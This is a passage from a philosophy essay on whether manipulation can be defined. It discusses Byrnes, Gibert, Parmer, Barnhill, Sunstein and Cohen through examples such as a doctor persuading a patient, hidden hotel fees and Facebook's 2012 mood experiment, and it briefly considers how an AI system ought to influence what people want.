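Byrnes also considers asking an AI system not to aim at any particular change in what people want, which is close to Armstrong's proposal about Petrov's breakfast. He says this fits our intuitions quite well, but he rejects it because nobody can explain a difficult idea without caring whether the listener understands it. He would like an AI system to be like an argumentative nerd who notices where you are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. One reader pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist might behave the same way.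 That is true, but it seems to be a problem about who is right. If the conspiracy theorist gives you his honest reasons and lets you examine them, he is persuading you of something false, and "manipulation" is probably the wrong word.

### Where an influence starts and how it travels

The main weakness of Byrnes's argument, as an argument against *defining* manipulation, is that it concerns where an action starts, while process definitions concern how influence gets from one person to another. Even if everything the patient does has causes that go back before her birth, a decision that would have changed if she had found the doctor's figures to be wrong still differs from one that would have stayed the same because she was too ashamed to refuse. We can describe this difference in the decisions' causes without mentioning an uncaused will.

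We also can't separate persuasion from manipulation by tracing an action to someone's will. If the doctor wants his patient to have the operation and convinces her with good evidence, her decision traces back to his will just as it would if he had lied. We could exclude the honest case because the evidence went through her own judgement, but then we would be separating the two by her judgement and not by whose will started it.

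*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) identifies a group of views in the free will debate on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. If one of these views is right, the everyday picture may contain more truth than Byrnes allows. The view would help explain how serious it is to be manipulated, but we would still need to know how being subject to another's will differs from taking good advice.

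Byrnes's argument causes trouble for definitions that rely on a "real" self. He says we tend to treat a motive as part of our own will if we are happy with it, and as a force acting on our will if we are not. When Irving's guilt trip stops Tonya from going back to her partner, she might later call the guilt her conscience if she is glad she stayed away, or say that Irving got inside her head if she regrets it. If manipulation is defined as overriding a person's *own* reason, whether Irving manipulated Tonya may depend on which of these she says. Byrnes warns against relying on such judgements in hindsight, since a brainwashed person would be glad of the brainwashing.

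So his argument would defeat a definition that says manipulated actions begin in someone else's will. It also makes definitions based on overriding or subverting a person's will less clear than they seemed. But it does little to weaken a definition based on whether the person has false beliefs or knows how someone is influencing her.

### Doing without a definition

Perhaps none of this matters much in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates people like Ackerman and Cohen, who think manipulation can't have a traditional definition, from people like Gibert, Barnhill and Sunstein, who have doubts about defining it or think we can get on with other work in the meantime.

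In "The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation", whose opening Soziopolis (2023) reprints, Gibert rejects the common view that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs or circumvents a person's practical reasoning. She thinks it is wrong when and because it infringes some other right against interference. Besides the basketball player, her examples include a shop assistant who shows a customer expensive suits first so that the price of a sweater will seem reasonable. This makes the customer's reasoning worse, but Gibert doesn't think the assistant wrongs him. According to the Wharton School's *Sophie Gibert*, she defended her view against Massimo Renzo's criticisms in a 2026 paper.

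If Gibert is right, we can ask which rights someone has infringed without first deciding whether he manipulated anyone. Parmer doubts that the question about rights is any easier. People disagree at least as much about rights, and a right not to be manipulated might turn out to be one of them, and then we would need to know what manipulation is. In a case he discusses, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Without a general theory of such rights, Parmer finds it ad hoc to accept that right while denying a right not to be manipulated.

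Parmer also thinks Gibert has to explain why so many people are mistaken when they complain about manipulation as such. This seems a little unfair, because "He manipulated me" could usefully sum up a complaint even if the wrong lies in something more specific, just as "He cheated" does.

Gibert's view is compatible with a process definition. She denies that the process is what makes manipulation wrong, but she doesn't deny that there is one. In a passage Parmer quotes, she limits her view to influence on someone's practical reasoning "not by providing additional reasons", which roughly describes a process. Her view could even make manipulation easier to define, because if harmless manipulation is common, a definition doesn't have to exclude every influence we find acceptable.

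Barnhill suggested in 2022 that for many purposes in applied ethics we should identify the feature that makes people complain of manipulation, and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment that would suit this approach. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some people fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, altering 689,003 feeds in all, to find out whether this would change the emotions they expressed, and it did. We could object that Facebook tried to alter people's moods without telling them, and discuss whether any company should do this, even if we never decided whether it was manipulation.

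This advice is sensible for an ethics committee judging a single case, but less helpful for deciding which cases to examine. If we object to the experiment because it was secret, we have to explain why we don't object to a doctor who secretly speaks more slowly to a deaf patient. Our explanation will probably mention that slower speech helps the patient understand, which means we are again comparing the processes by which each influence works.

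Sunstein doubts that a single definition will "exhaust the territory", and he offers two quite different accounts. He also proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. One of his examples is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out another $90 in fees. A law could require hotels to show the full price even if philosophers still disagree about whether flattery is manipulation.

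But he still wants to define the word. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says we first need "clarity on what manipulation is and why it's bad". In an earlier definition, which Cohen quotes, he called an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

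Sunstein says that the word "sufficiently" leaves the definition somewhat open, and that it should. Cohen replies that conventions about influence then determine what is sufficient, and that no definition can capture them all. He may be right about borderline cases such as the cookies, but many cases aren't borderline. The hotel's guests can't reflect on a fee they don't know about, whatever their society's conventions are, and we can establish that by looking at what the hotel told them.
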